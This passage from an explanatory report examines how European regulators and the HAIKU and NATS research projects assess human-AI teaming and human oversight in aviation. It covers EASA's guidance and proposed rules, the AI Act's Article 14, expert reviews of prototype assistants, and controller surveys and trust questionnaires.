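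### What EASA wants a teammate to do

Issue 02 contains nine objectives on human-AI teaming, which mostly describe abilities that the applicant should design into the system:

- **Understanding the situation:** it forms its own picture, reinforces the operator's, and supports a shared one.
- **Checking:** it asks the operator to validate decisions for which procedures require a cross-check, much as two crew members check each other today.
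- **Arguing:** it recognises a poor strategy in a complex situation, proposes a better one with reasons, and can handle a rejection. When something fails, it shares its diagnosis, the cause, a remedy and the likely consequences.
- **Watching the operator:** it detects poor decisions under time pressure, then alerts and assists.
- **Sharing the work:** it modifies the allocation of tasks, or accepts a change to it.

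Under the objective on poor decisions, the machine monitors the person, which reverses the usual arrangement. EASA suggests that the system could detect stress in the operator's voice. It also acknowledges that a decision can only be judged by the information available at the time, and that operators today often correct a hurried decision with later ones. A system that objected too early would interrupt a controller who was about to fix the problem. The objective sets no limit on such false alarms, and the applicant has to define what counts as a poor decision.

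EASA's objective on task allocation is also broad. The system should be able "to modify and/or to accept the modification" of the allocation pattern. In both of EASA's examples, the pilot initiates the change, either by handing over radio communication for the rest of the flight or by requesting a single check. A system that only carried out such requests would meet the objective, but it would be hard to distinguish from a good tool.

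Issue 02 gives no numerical time limits where time matters most. Its guidance on cross-checks calls for information "in a timely manner" and for "timely intervention" by the operator. EASA had a reason to leave the limits open, since one set would hardly suit both a landing and a change of cruising altitude. But two applicants could then allow very different times for a veto and both report that they had met the objective. Objectives this general need more detail, which the HAIKU project, the developer of the tower assistant, tried to supply with 165 more specific requirements.

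### From guidance to proposed rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes it as covering Levels 1 and 2. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* (2026) gave February 2026 as the closing date for comments. The proposal is generic, but a second one, planned for 2026, would write the specifications into the rules for each area of aviation.

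EASA then released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments closing on 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, where the operator is remote or absent, and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). When EASA listed its recent work for the Asia-Pacific conference in September, Issue 03 was still a proposal and the second NPA was not on the list, so the levels remained guidance and proposals rather than binding rules.

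The NPA would simplify one part of an assessment. EASA told Halldale, for its trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, that the proposal does not permit systems to keep learning in service in certified environments. Developers would train a new version offline and introduce it through a documented change process. In the FAA's terms, the proposal allows "learned" AI but not "learning" AI. The people who work with the system will still keep learning, and their habits can change without a software update.

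The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers. It warned against rules that might be read as granting AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. This is a direct objection to Level 2B, where the operator has only partial authority. EASA maintains in Issue 02 that the operator still has full oversight at Level 2 and remains accountable. That may not reassure pilots, who would have to answer for decisions the system had made with some independence.

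The disagreement is not yet urgent. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, said in the same article that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and expects approvals at Level 3B in 2050. This is hard to reconcile with Weitering's 2024 report that EASA expected teaming this decade, so neither forecast deserves much weight.

According to mefby.vercel.app, Proposed Issue 03 describes two ways to oversee a Level 3 system when no operator is watching. In remote oversight, a person steps in only after an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate automated system monitors it in place of a human. Delegated oversight would need strong evidence that the automated overseer does not fail in the same situations as the system it oversees. Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarms fail also applies here. Responsibility at this level is also unsettled,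 and in September 2026 EASA still listed "who remains responsible" among the questions for authorities to put to applicants.

### ALTAI and Article 14

Aviation applicants also have to consider a more general checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). An expert group set up by the European Commission published it in 2020 for organisations to use on their own systems. It covers seven requirements, including privacy and accountability. EASA includes a version adapted to aviation in an annex to Issue 02.

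ALTAI's first requirement is human agency and oversight. The questions on agency are about the system's effect on people, including whether they might confuse its output with a human's decision, whether they might rely on it too much, and what the organisation has done to prevent that. The questions on oversight are about control. The respondent states whether the system is self-learning or autonomous and which kind of human oversight it has:

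- **Human in the loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle.
- **Human on the loop:** a person can intervene during the design cycle and monitors the system in operation.
- **Human in command:** a person oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider effects, and decides when and how to use it.

Other questions are whether the overseers have had specific training, whether there are ways to detect and respond to harmful effects, and whether a stop button or a procedure can abort an operation safely.

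The questions on over-reliance, which have no direct equivalent in the Partnership on AI's form, are an advantage because they prompt a developer to think about what operators will do after months of good advice. The definition of "in the loop" is weaker because it depends on whether a person can intervene. The tower controller meets it even while busy on the radio and unable to look at the screen. What a stop button needs to do also depends on the job. A dispatcher can often hold a train at a signal, but a pilot cannot stop an aircraft in the air, so a safe abort requires another way to keep flying.

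ALTAI is voluntary, but Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes similar concerns a legal requirement for high-risk systems. These systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

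Article 14 thus comes closer than EASA's levels to what an override needs in practice, since a right to reverse a decision is of little use to someone who cannot interpret the decision. The word "effectively" leaves room to demand evidence from operation. But the article sets no minimum time for intervention and no test of whether overseers catch errors, so much will depend on technical standards and sector rules.

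### Which systems the AI Act covers, and when

The EU changed the timetable with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The obligations for high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure, will now apply from 2 December 2027 (Mondaq, 2026) instead of 2 August 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). For AI that serves as a safety component in products under EU product legislation, the date is now 2 August 2028 (Mondaq, 2026).

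These dates do not affect all transport in the same way:

- **Road traffic management:** the Act lists safety components used in managing road traffic among its high-risk uses, together with those used in supplying electricity. Article 14 will therefore apply directly from December 2027 to, for example, AI that controls the lanes in a tunnel.
- **Vehicles:** cars fall under a part of the Act that relies on sectoral law to bring in the requirements, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly.
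- **Aviation:** the Act works through aviation law here too, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response. The August 2028 date does not by itself bring Article 14 into a cockpit or a control tower.
- **Rail:** trains and rail systems also depend on sectoral law. The Act's list of high-risk infrastructure names road traffic but not rail traffic, so a dispatcher's assistant would probably come under the rail rules as well.

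A motorway traffic controller may therefore have a directly applicable right to effective oversight before an air traffic controller does, even though air traffic control has a much longer history of safety regulation. This is because aviation already has a certification process, and the EU chose to add the AI requirements to it instead of running a second process.

A system can also fall outside the high-risk category. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, so functions that only assist users or improve performance do not count automatically, provided their failure creates no risk to health or safety. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 cover systems that inform a human decision. Mondaq explains that referring a person to relevant data can count as preparatory work and be exempt, whereas a specific recommendation plays a "decisive role" and is not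 exempt. This distinction resembles EASA's between 1A and 1B, and it prevents a developer from avoiding the rules just by leaving final approval to a human.

Systems in service before the dates come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A traffic centre that installs an assistant in November 2027 might therefore use it for years before Article 14 applies. According to Mondaq, it is unclear whether the delay also covers public authorities, which run many such centres.

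### A fixed level and a changing operation

EASA's scheme is open to an objection close to Jamieson and Skraaning's criticism of earlier models: a level describes what the designers intended, which may differ from what happens in service. EASA accepts part of this objection in Issue 02, noting that automation can move between levels during operation, for instance in another phase of flight or after a failure, whereas the AI level is static and reflects the highest capability the system offers. The AI level is meant to give all of aviation a common reference for deciding which objectives apply.

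The European research project AI4REALNET studies AI for operating power grids, railways and air traffic. It considers three modes: full human control with help from AI, co-learning, in which people and AI learn from each other, and full AI control. On EASA's scale, the first is roughly Level 1B and the last is Level 3. Co-learning is hard to place because EASA's levels are based on authority and have no category for who learns from whom. If one product offered both full human control and full AI control, EASA's rule would put it at Level 3 permanently, even if controllers kept it in the first mode on most days. That is a sensible precaution when deciding how much proof to demand, but the single level would be a poor description of how controllers use the product on an ordinary shift.

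The opposite error is more dangerous. Controllers may gradually stop examining an assistant's sequences, so that it in effect decides alone. It would still be classified as 2A because they can override it.

EASA replies that a level was never meant to be sufficient. In its September 2026 paper, it writes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and calls for a workable role with training, clear responsibility, alerts, an override and a means of recovery. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and how they will detect misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

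This is a good reply as far as it goes, because it directs attention to the operator's actual situation. Issue 02 supports it by requiring applicants to describe how people will use the system when it is not performing as expected, and by saying they should involve operators' representatives in design and testing. But an applicant who believes in the product will probably answer that the human role is realistic, just as nearly all of the Partnership's case studies reported that human and machine had the same goals. For the tower assistant, a convincing answer would include how long controllers have to veto a sequence on a busy morning, and how many deliberately bad sequences they catch in that time.

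## Expert reviews of prototype systems

A design team can start assessing a system long before it enters service. In an expert review, the team and human-factors specialists go through a long list of requirements, decide whether the prototype meets each one, and record their reasons.

HAIKU, the project that developed the tower assistant, used this method on several prototypes. According to the European Commission's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, the project ran from September 2022 to August 2025 and cost about €8.2 million, of which the EU paid about €5.8 million.

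### The HAIKU requirements

Barry Kirwan of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, drew the list of requirements from decades of human-factors research, aviation standards, the AI Act and EASA's guidance. The version in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* has 165 requirements in eight areas, and 51 of those requirements also appear in EASA's guidance.

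| Area | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 (human and AI autonomy 7, balance of tasks 13, human oversight 10) |
| Sense-making | 44 (shared situation awareness 12, trustworthy information 12, explainability 13, emergencies and other abnormal events 7) |
| Communication | 21 (speech and gestures 11, dialogue 10) |
| Teamworking | 11 |
| Managing errors and failures | 13 |
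| Competencies and training | 18 |
| Organisational readiness | 25 |

The published counts add up to 167, so two of them are probably slightly off. More importantly, the list has only 11 requirements for teamworking, and these are based largely on existing practice. Kirwan calls teamworking possibly the area most in need of research.

Several requirements cover topics missing from the Partnership on AI's form. One is that the human has enough information to take over safely if the AI unexpectedly gives up control. Another is that the human can monitor and adjust how the AI ranks its goals. A third is that operators have enough displays without AI processing to check the state of the system for themselves. Applying the third requirement would have exposed the weakness of the runway debris detector, whose users could not see what it had missed.

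In *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) say that a human-factors practitioner should lead the review. The other reviewers should be the design owner, an AI developer and at least one operator who has tried a simulation or mock-up. For each requirement, they can answer yes or no, mark it as irrelevant, or postpone it until the design is more mature. If a relevant requirement is not met, the design should change.

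### Three prototypes under review

Between December 2023 and January 2025, the design teams of three prototypes went through the requirements, typically in a full day each.

The first prototype was FOCUS, a cockpit assistant for a single pilot startled by something like a lightning strike. Startle can disrupt a person's thinking for about 20 seconds. FOCUS detects it from signs such as breathing, heart rate and skin conductance. It then uses an eye tracker to check whether the pilot is looking at the instrument the emergency procedure requires, and highlights that instrument if not. The pilot can switch FOCUS off at any time.

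The review of FOCUS raised 27 issues for the designers to consider or to test in a second round of simulations. Kirwan lists the refinements that followed, including changes to how the display shows whether the assistant is on, spoken guidance, and measurements of workload. Some of the listed refinements are questions the team considered rather than changes, including how a pilot could keep an overview of the flight while the assistant draws attention to single instruments, and whether its prompts might interfere with other alerts. It is also hard to tell how much the review contributed to the refinements, because feedback from the first simulations, with five pilots, had already included the idea of a voice to back up the highlighting.

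The second prototype, COMBI, helps a two-pilot crew find another airport when they can reach neither their destination nor their planned alternate. It offers up to three airports in less than a minute, whereas a crew takes 12 to 15 minutes to do the search themselves. Unlike users of the other two prototypes, the crew can directly correct a difference in goals by changing the priorities COMBI uses to select airports.

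The third prototype was the tower assistant. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) describes its review in more detail. By then HAIKU had turned the list into a web app with 180 requirements, and the reviewers applied the 95 that suited the assistant's EASA level and maturity. They did this in one day, or about five minutes per requirement. The assistant met most of them, but it did not estimate how certain its proposals were or show controllers which data it had ignored. It also did not show the trade-offs behind a sequence, because the team thought this would overload a controller at work. The team agreed that a later version could include some of this information in its more detailed explanations.

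### How much the answers prove

The published answers are more positive than the justifications beside them. For example, one question covers both whether users trust the AI without over-trusting it and whether they are taught to recognise its malfunctions. The answer was yes for all three prototypes. But according to the justification, the pilots and controllers did not over-trust the assistants because they knew the assistants were prototypes, and nobody had taught them to recognise faults. The answer to the second part was therefore no, and the answer to the first may not hold once the product is in service and has worked well for a year.

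The question of whether people could detect the AI's errors and step in also received a single "yes" for all three prototypes, on the grounds that pilots had noticed mistakes during the simulations. But in July 2026, Stroeve and colleagues wrote that controllers' ability to detect errors by one of the prototypes, the tower assistant, had not yet been tested, a gap the single answer had concealed.

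The answers about data have a similar problem. In the 2025 review, the tower assistant's predictions were based on "tens of thousands of landings in varied conditions". Stroeve and colleagues say the module that predicts landing times learned from about 1,000 hours of training simulations, containing roughly 10,000 landings and 10,000 departures. They warn that it may perform less well with the variations of real traffic.

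A reader can find these discrepancies only because the reviewers had to justify their answers. That is a good reason to require written evidence and to pay more attention to it than to the number of requirements a design meets.

The reviewers also had a stake in the result, since designers helped to judge their own design and the operators had often helped to develop it. They knew the prototype well, but may have missed the same problems they missed while developing it. For the tower assistant, six people also spent a day on a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a group takes each step of a task and considers what would happen if it were, for example, "not done" or done "later than" intended. They judged a false alarm more serious than a missed one. If the assistant misses a fast arrival, the controller can still reorder the traffic, perhaps a little late, whereas a false alarm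 could produce a dangerous sequence. By the end, the controllers and the product owner felt confident that they could compensate for the assistant's failures. But that was their own opinion, and because no data scientists took part, the exercise covered only what appears on the screen and how controllers respond.

HAIKU also had no control group. Researchers could test what the review adds by giving the same prototype to two teams, letting only one use the requirements, and comparing the resulting designs in a simulator. Kirwan's main evidence that the approach works is that the teams found it useful and changed their designs. That is a reasonable basis for using it again, but finding 27 issues might mean the review was thorough, the prototype was weak or the definition of "issue" was broad. Fixing one issue can also create another. For example, spoken guidance might help a startled pilot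 who is looking at the wrong instrument, but it might also mask an alarm.

### Does silence count as a decision?

The tower assistant has now been assessed often enough to compare the findings. The 2025 paper reports that the assistant implements its own proposal if the controller does nothing for a short time. The process Stroeve and colleagues describe is less drastic than this sounds.

When the assistant changes the sequence, the new numbers blink on the electronic strips to attract the controller's attention, and a brief reason appears with them. If the controller does nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays on the screen. No aircraft moves as a result, because the controller still clears every landing and take-off by voice. There is no button for accepting a proposal. A controller who disagrees, even after the blinking stops, clicks on the aircraft they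 want to go first and clears it, and the assistant updates the order to match.

Silence can still contribute to an accident. In one of Stroeve and colleagues' scenarios, an arrival is first in the sequence and a departure second. The assistant calculates that there is time for the departure to go first and swaps them. The controller, distracted by something near the runway, misses the blinking that signals the swap. After a moment of confusion, they read the strips and clear the departure, though they never decided on the new order themselves. By now the arrival is too close, and its crew have to abandon the landing and go around.

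The usual classifications all depend on how an assessor treats that missed proposal:

| Instrument | Silence counts as the controller's decision | Silence does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan's scale | Level 6 on paper, but close to 5, because the controller has in effect approved the order | Level 6 on paper, but close to 7, because the assistant changes the order and then reports it |
| EASA's levels | 2A, because the assistant carries out the operator's decision | Closer to 2B in authority, because the assistant chose without approval, though it cannot reallocate tasks |
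| Partnership on AI: parallel or in turns? (9) | In turns; silence is the controller's reply | Partly parallel; the assistant continues without a reply |
| Partnership on AI: who contributes more to decisions? (10) | The controller, who settles every order | The assistant, whenever nobody objects |
| Partnership on AI: how much agency? (11) | Controller full, assistant limited | Controller high, assistant moderate |

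HAIKU's own classification is 2A. The table concerns the order on the strips. For the movement of the aircraft, the assistant only suggests an action that the controller carries out, which is Sheridan's level 4 and EASA's 1B. The classification therefore depends partly on whether the assessor regards the displayed order as an action or as advice.

The answers to the Partnership's other questions about the collaboration depend less on this. The assistant is proactive, and controllers use it repeatedly, but it does not learn from them in service. Its goals are fairly clear but not fully aligned with the controllers'. Controllers found it too cautious and sometimes inefficient, which is surprising for software meant to make better use of the runway.

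A sensible rule would count silence as a decision only if the controller has seen the proposal and had time to judge it. But a log of clicks looks the same whether the controller agreed or wasn't paying attention. To tell the difference, an assessor would need to use eye tracking, or pause a simulation and ask the controller what the current order is and why. The HAZOP group suggested that the designers consider an accept-or-reject function. This would make the log clearer, but it would also add a task when the controller is busiest, and people can click "accept" without thinking.

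### Interdependence analysis

A level of automation gives the whole system one label, so it poorly describes an assistant that settles the plan but cannot clear an aircraft. *Coactive Design* (Johnson et al., 2014) presents a more detailed method called interdependence analysis. An analyst breaks the job into steps and records who could perform each step and who could support them. A party may be able to do a step reliably alone, do it alone but less reliably, contribute only with help, or not do it at all. Support may be essential, or it may only improve reliability or efficiency.

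The analyst then works out whether each party needs to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, or direct it. Directing includes warnings and suggestions as well as commands. These needs become design requirements.

Here is a short version for the tower assistant, based on Stroeve and colleagues' description of how it works:

| Step | Who can perform it | Who can support it | What each must observe, predict and direct |
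|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that an arrival is too fast | The assistant, often earlier; the controller, from radar | Each can back up the other | The controller must see which aircraft is involved, predict when the estimate may be wrong (for example, in unusual wind) and be able to contact the crew |
| Work out a new order | Either | The other | The controller must see the order and the reason for it, and predict how many strips may change; they cannot adjust the assistant's priorities |
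| Settle the order | The controller; the assistant by default | The assistant, by drawing attention to the change | The controller must notice the change, know it will stay, and be able to reverse it; the assistant would need to detect whether the controller has seen it |
| Clear an aircraft | The controller only | The assistant, by flagging a risky choice | The assistant must register the clearance, which it does through the controller's click; the controller must predict how quickly the crew will react |
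| Recover from a bad order | The controller and the flight crew | The assistant, if it is still working | The controller must see whether the assistant has failed, predict what the crew will do, and be able to instruct the aircraft or switch the assistant off |

The main weakness, shown in the third row, is that the assistant cannot detect inattention. It registers disagreement when the controller clicks on a different aircraft, but if nobody notices the change, it treats the new order as settled.

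The last row shows the opposite problem. Kirwan and colleagues considered what would happen if the connection between the assistant and the display failed. The sequence on the screen would stop updating, and the controller would not learn of any change. An unchanged strip could therefore mean either that the order is still good or that the connection is down. They concluded that the controller must always be able to see the state of the connection.

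The same study found two more situations that a fuller table would include. Unannounced flight-school aircraft can appear on the radar without an electronic strip, so the assistant leaves them out of its sequence until the controller creates strips by hand. And if the sequence changes during a handover, the incoming controller has to understand the traffic and the change at the same time. Kirwan and colleagues suggested adding a short briefing on the assistant to the handover checklist.

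Interdependence analysis still relies on the judgement of whoever fills in the table. It can establish that the controller needs to notice a blinking strip, but not how often they will notice it. Its advantage over a level of automation is that it gives the assessor something specific to test.

### Readiness levels and the final HAIKU results

A review can also show that a prototype is not ready for the next stage of testing. Stroeve and Everdij, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), developed a framework for this purpose with Kirwan. It combines two nine-step scales. Technology readiness levels, which originated at NASA, run from basic principles to a system proven in operation. Human readiness levels measure whether the intended users can work with the technology, and run from basic research on human performance to monitored use in service. The two should advance together. If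 software works well in a laboratory but no representative users have tried it, its technology readiness is higher than its human readiness.

At each stage, the assessors build critical scenarios, such as the missed sequence change, and use them to examine up to ten areas of performance, including safety, human factors, responsibility, liability and efficiency. They rate each area as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, and give it more than one rating if the evidence is inconclusive. This is better than a plain yes or no because readers can see the uncertainty without studying the justifications.

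Stroeve and colleagues applied the framework to the tower assistant at two stages. The first prototype was at level 4 on both scales. The final one completed level 5 and was tested in the kind of realistic simulation that level 6 requires, but needed too many improvements to reach that level. By then the assessors had ruled out an "unacceptable" rating for safety, resilience, human factors and accountability, but not for responsibility or liability. Nobody had defined what the system's developers were responsible for, and a controller who followed bad advice might be liable for the result.

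The simulation took place in the spring of 2025, in a full training simulator of the tower at Alicante, Spain's busiest single-runway airport. Eight controllers took part, one at a time, handling up to 40 arrivals and departures an hour, and could choose whether to use the assistant. In interviews afterwards, they valued it most as an extra safety net and found its explanations clear. Some wanted explanations earlier, to have more time to react, and they asked for sequence changes to stand out more. The second request is worrying because a change stays in place if the controller doesn't notice it.

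The simulation did not test whether controllers would detect bad sequences, although the HAZOP had recommended such a test. Stroeve and colleagues recommend it again, and also recommend testing the landing-time predictions on data from real operations. As of their July 2026 paper, the prototype had not gone into operation at Alicante.

Reviews take less time and fewer people than simulations, which helps explain why teams do so many of them first. The review of the tower assistant took six people one day, whereas Stroeve and colleagues estimate 90 days and eight people for the simulation. It makes sense to find problems such as unclear labels in a review before paying for a simulator, as long as nobody treats the review as a substitute for the simulation.

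Some of the framework's ratings also rest on little evidence. For accountability and responsibility, the main source was an interview with a director of the air traffic organisation that was helping to develop the assistant. When asked whether the organisation monitored the AI's error rates, the director replied "100%!", but it had no AI in operation, so the reply was a promise about future practice. Elsewhere, Stroeve and colleagues list the lack of defined methods for monitoring risk as a weakness. They also acknowledge they have not compared their framework with other approaches.

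### Examining an AI as a trainee controller

Another way to reduce the designers' influence is to use a standard that existed before the AI did. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) assess AI agents on a regulator-certified simulator curriculum used to train and test human controllers. Expert human instructors help judge the agents' performance. The team comes from NATS, which provides air traffic control in the UK, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. They argue that academic versions of air traffic control are often simpler than the real work.

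*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes the simulation behind this work, which covers flights between airports rather than around a runway. The simulation reproduces NATS's assessment course for trainees. Qualified controllers can watch the AI handle traffic, question it, intervene, and replay what happened. They can also work alongside the AI in the simulation.

This approach avoids some weaknesses of the HAIKU reviews. The exercises were not written to suit the AI, and the instructors already have a standard for what a competent trainee does. The assessment is not fully independent, because NATS also helped to create the framework, but an instructor whose job includes failing human trainees is probably a tougher judge than a product owner.

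However, the curriculum was designed for people. If a trainee handles a set of exercises well, an instructor can reasonably expect them to cope with a slightly different situation. The same result is weaker evidence for software, which can fail in ways that no trainee would. The developers of the digital twin therefore use the course alongside broader tests on real traffic data.

A pass would also be evidence of how well the AI controls traffic, but not of how well it works with a human controller. The tower assistant could produce excellent sequences and still leave its user unable to spot the rare bad one. The digital twin could help test this, since qualified controllers can intervene while the AI is working. Researchers could have the AI issue an unsafe instruction and measure how long the controller takes to notice and correct it.

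## Surveys and rating scales answered by operators

Surveys and rating scales collect answers directly from the people who will use a prototype, whereas expert reviewers judge it largely on those people's behalf.

These instruments record operators' own experience of a system, while descriptive forms such as the Partnership on AI's record features of the system itself. Two controllers who use the same assistant can rate "I felt in control" at 2 and 5 and both be right, so agreement between raters is not a test of such a scale. Agreement does matter for a descriptive form, because people who disagree about who contributes more to a system's decisions can examine the system and may find that one of them is wrong. Preference surveys measure what people would want from a system that they may never have used.

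### What controllers and pilots want

Svensson and Rönnberg (2022) surveyed 113 working air traffic controllers in Sweden for *Expected teamwork attributes between human operator and automation in air traffic control*. The respondents averaged 20.9 years of experience, and 91 were 40 or older. They rated 14 statements about teamwork with automation from 1 (very much disagree) to 5 (very much agree).

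Among the statements about their own role, controllers agreed most that they should be able to trust the automation and to take control from it whenever they wanted. Both statements ranked significantly above being able to delegate control to it. Among the statements about the automation, they agreed least that it should make decisions without them, take control from them if necessary, or know their stress level. They were more willing for it to know their workload. Their reluctance to share their stress level fits poorly with EASA's suggestion that a system might detect stress in an operator's voice. Experience made no significant difference to any of the ratings.

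Svensson and Rönnberg suggest that the reluctance to delegate could be a sign of low trust, though one would also expect it from people who have to answer for the outcome. The questionnaire did not specify whether "control" meant full or partial control, and none of its statements described a veto with a time limit, so the results are little help in deciding how much time a controller should get to object to a proposal. The written answers also varied more than the rankings suggest. One controller wrote "I will not become a monitor over the system", and another "Just let me monitor".

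IFATCA, the controllers' international federation, takes a firmer position. Its *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024) holds that the human operator always stays in control and that only people decide how much authority to delegate to technology. It advises against using levels of automation, because the usual scales treat human and machine separately and have full automation as their end point. Its main argument is that designers cannot foresee every situation, so operators need to be active enough to deal with surprises. IFATCA thus warns against the role preferred by the controller who wants only to monitor. The policy also spreads responsibility across operators, supervisors, designers and decision-makers, which the Swedish statements did not cover.

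A later survey found people less opposed to handing work over. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports the answers of 231 aviation professionals to eight imagined cases, each rated from 1 to 7. EASA released the results in September 2025, although the survey had closed in January 2024. Three of the cases concern who is in control:

- **A digital controller working with a human planner:** the AI detects and resolves conflicts and talks to aircraft, while a person coordinates traffic into and out of the sector. Comfort and acceptance both averaged 4.78, and trust 4.59. About 58% leaned towards accepting the arrangement and 20% against.
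- **An AI that replaces the controller, who must take over if it fails:** comfort averaged 3.52, and 49% leaned against accepting it.
- **A system that takes over from the pilot and starts a go-around:** acceptance averaged 4.27, close to the midpoint of 4.

Respondents seem to have been less concerned about the machine having a large role than about losing the skills they would need to take over from it. Bainbridge made the same argument. However, the survey was not limited to controllers and pilots. Most respondents worked in technical areas of aviation, and about 17% worked for national authorities. Many were imagining someone else's job, so their answers do not contradict those of the Swedish controllers.

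When Berlenga asked respondents who was accountable in a human-AI team, 39% chose the organisation that deploys the system and 6% chose the human user, though this may not reassure operators who expect a court to blame them.

For pilots, the most recent statement is a policy paper, not a survey. In *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), the European and international pilots' associations assert that humans must retain full control and accountability in all operations. According to African Pilot (2026), the associations want AI to present options instead of directives, and pilots always to be able to override it. The paper does not show how many pilots agree with these positions.

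### Reliability and validity

A scale is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Cronbach's alpha, a common check on reliability, shows whether people who score high on one item also tend to score high on the others. Krippendorff's alpha instead measures agreement between raters.

Suppose that four controllers rate three statements about an assistant from 1 to 5:

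| Controller | "I can rely on it" | "It does what I expect" | "I would use it in heavy traffic" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Variance | 1.25 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 11.25 |

With *k* items, the formula is:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\text{sum of the item variances}}{\text{variance of the totals}}\right)$$

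The item variances add up to 4.25, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 4.25/11.25), or about 0.93. Researchers often look for at least 0.7. If the answers to the three items were unrelated, the variance of the totals would roughly equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be close to zero.

Asking the same thing three times is an easy way to get a high Cronbach's alpha, but three versions of "I like this assistant" would probably reveal little about trust. A low alpha can be harmless when the items cover different subjects. An operator may be sure that they can stop a system but doubt that it has the right priorities, so a questionnaire that covers both should report a separate score for each.

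Validity takes more work to establish. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Goillau, Kelly and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes several kinds. A questionnaire has face validity if it looks reasonable to people who know the job, and item validity if each question reflects some part of the concept. It has concurrent validity if its scores correlate with objective measures of the task taken at the same time, and predictive validity if they correlate with later measures. Experienced controllers can judge the first two kinds in a meeting. Safety assessors most need the other two, which require data on what people do.

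### EUROCONTROL's SHAPE questionnaires

In 2000, EUROCONTROL started a project called Solutions for Human-Automation Partnerships in European ATM (SHAPE), where ATM stands for air traffic management. The project produced measures of several effects of automation on controllers. EUROCONTROL proposed two measures of situation awareness. Controllers answer questions during a simulation for one and fill in the other afterwards. EUROCONTROL's *A Tool for the Assessment of the Impact of Change* (2004) describes a measure of mental workload and a pilot study of its validity.

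The trust measure is the SHAPE ATM Trust Index (SATI). Controllers rate their overall trust as a percentage at the start and end of a period, then rate components of trust such as reliability and how well they understand the tool. This follows earlier research, mostly on industrial process control, which treated trust as a matter of degree.

Goillau and colleagues tried the index with four controllers and then with twenty, in simulations in late 2000. The average scores were low when the simulated tools had technical problems, which suggests the index picked up something real. But the twenty controllers objected that they either trusted a tool or did not, and that only their confidence in it varied. In a follow-up, 78% agreed with a statement to that effect. They could all complete the form, but because a trust level of 57% meant nothing to them, they had rated their confidence instead of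 the trust its wording referred to.

Fifty-six percent of controllers could name a minimum reliability they would require before using a tool, and their answers ranged from 99.95% to 100%. The acceptable failure rate was never or once a year. These figures may reflect concern about liability more than trust. One controller pointed out that after an accident, a judge would ask why they had relied on a tool they did not trust. The kind of failure also mattered more than the number. Controllers said they could tolerate a tool missing a complicated conflict, but would stop trusting it if it missed one simple head-on conflict.

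### The teamwork questionnaire

The SHAPE teamwork questionnaire comes closest to human-AI teaming, although "team" here means the human controllers. In *A Measure to Assess the Impact of Automation on Teamwork*, Roessingh and Zon (2004) used research on teams in air traffic control, nuclear power, anaesthesia and offshore oil to build a model of the skills, knowledge and attitudes that teamwork needs. They then wrote 33 statements to match the model, using existing attitude questionnaires as examples. Typical statements are that it is clear which tasks the system does entirely by itself, and that the system helps the controller take command if the situation requires it.

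The questionnaire was tested in a simulator of the tower at Amsterdam Schiphol, with one team of three controllers: a departure planner, a ground controller and a tower controller. The team completed six runs, three with the usual separate planning tools and three with automation that shared information between those tools. The departure planner wore an eye tracker, and observers counted what the controllers said to each other. The controllers rated their workload and situation awareness after each run, but filled in the teamwork questionnaire only once, at the end.

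For each statement, Roessingh and Zon then predicted how behaviour or workload should have differed between the runs if the ratings were accurate, and checked the prediction against the recordings. They called an item "validated" if the measurements fully supported the rating, and "verified" if the measurements merely did not contradict it. They validated 3 items, verified 14 and failed to validate 16.

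The researchers describe the questionnaire as "partly validated", which overstates the evidence. The tower controller mostly answered 3 for lack of an opinion, so the analysis used only two people's ratings. No statistical test was possible. The researchers chose the measurements after seeing the ratings, which made the two more likely to match. They also counted an item as verified if controllers had expected no difference and the data showed none, but with so few runs a real difference could easily go unnoticed.

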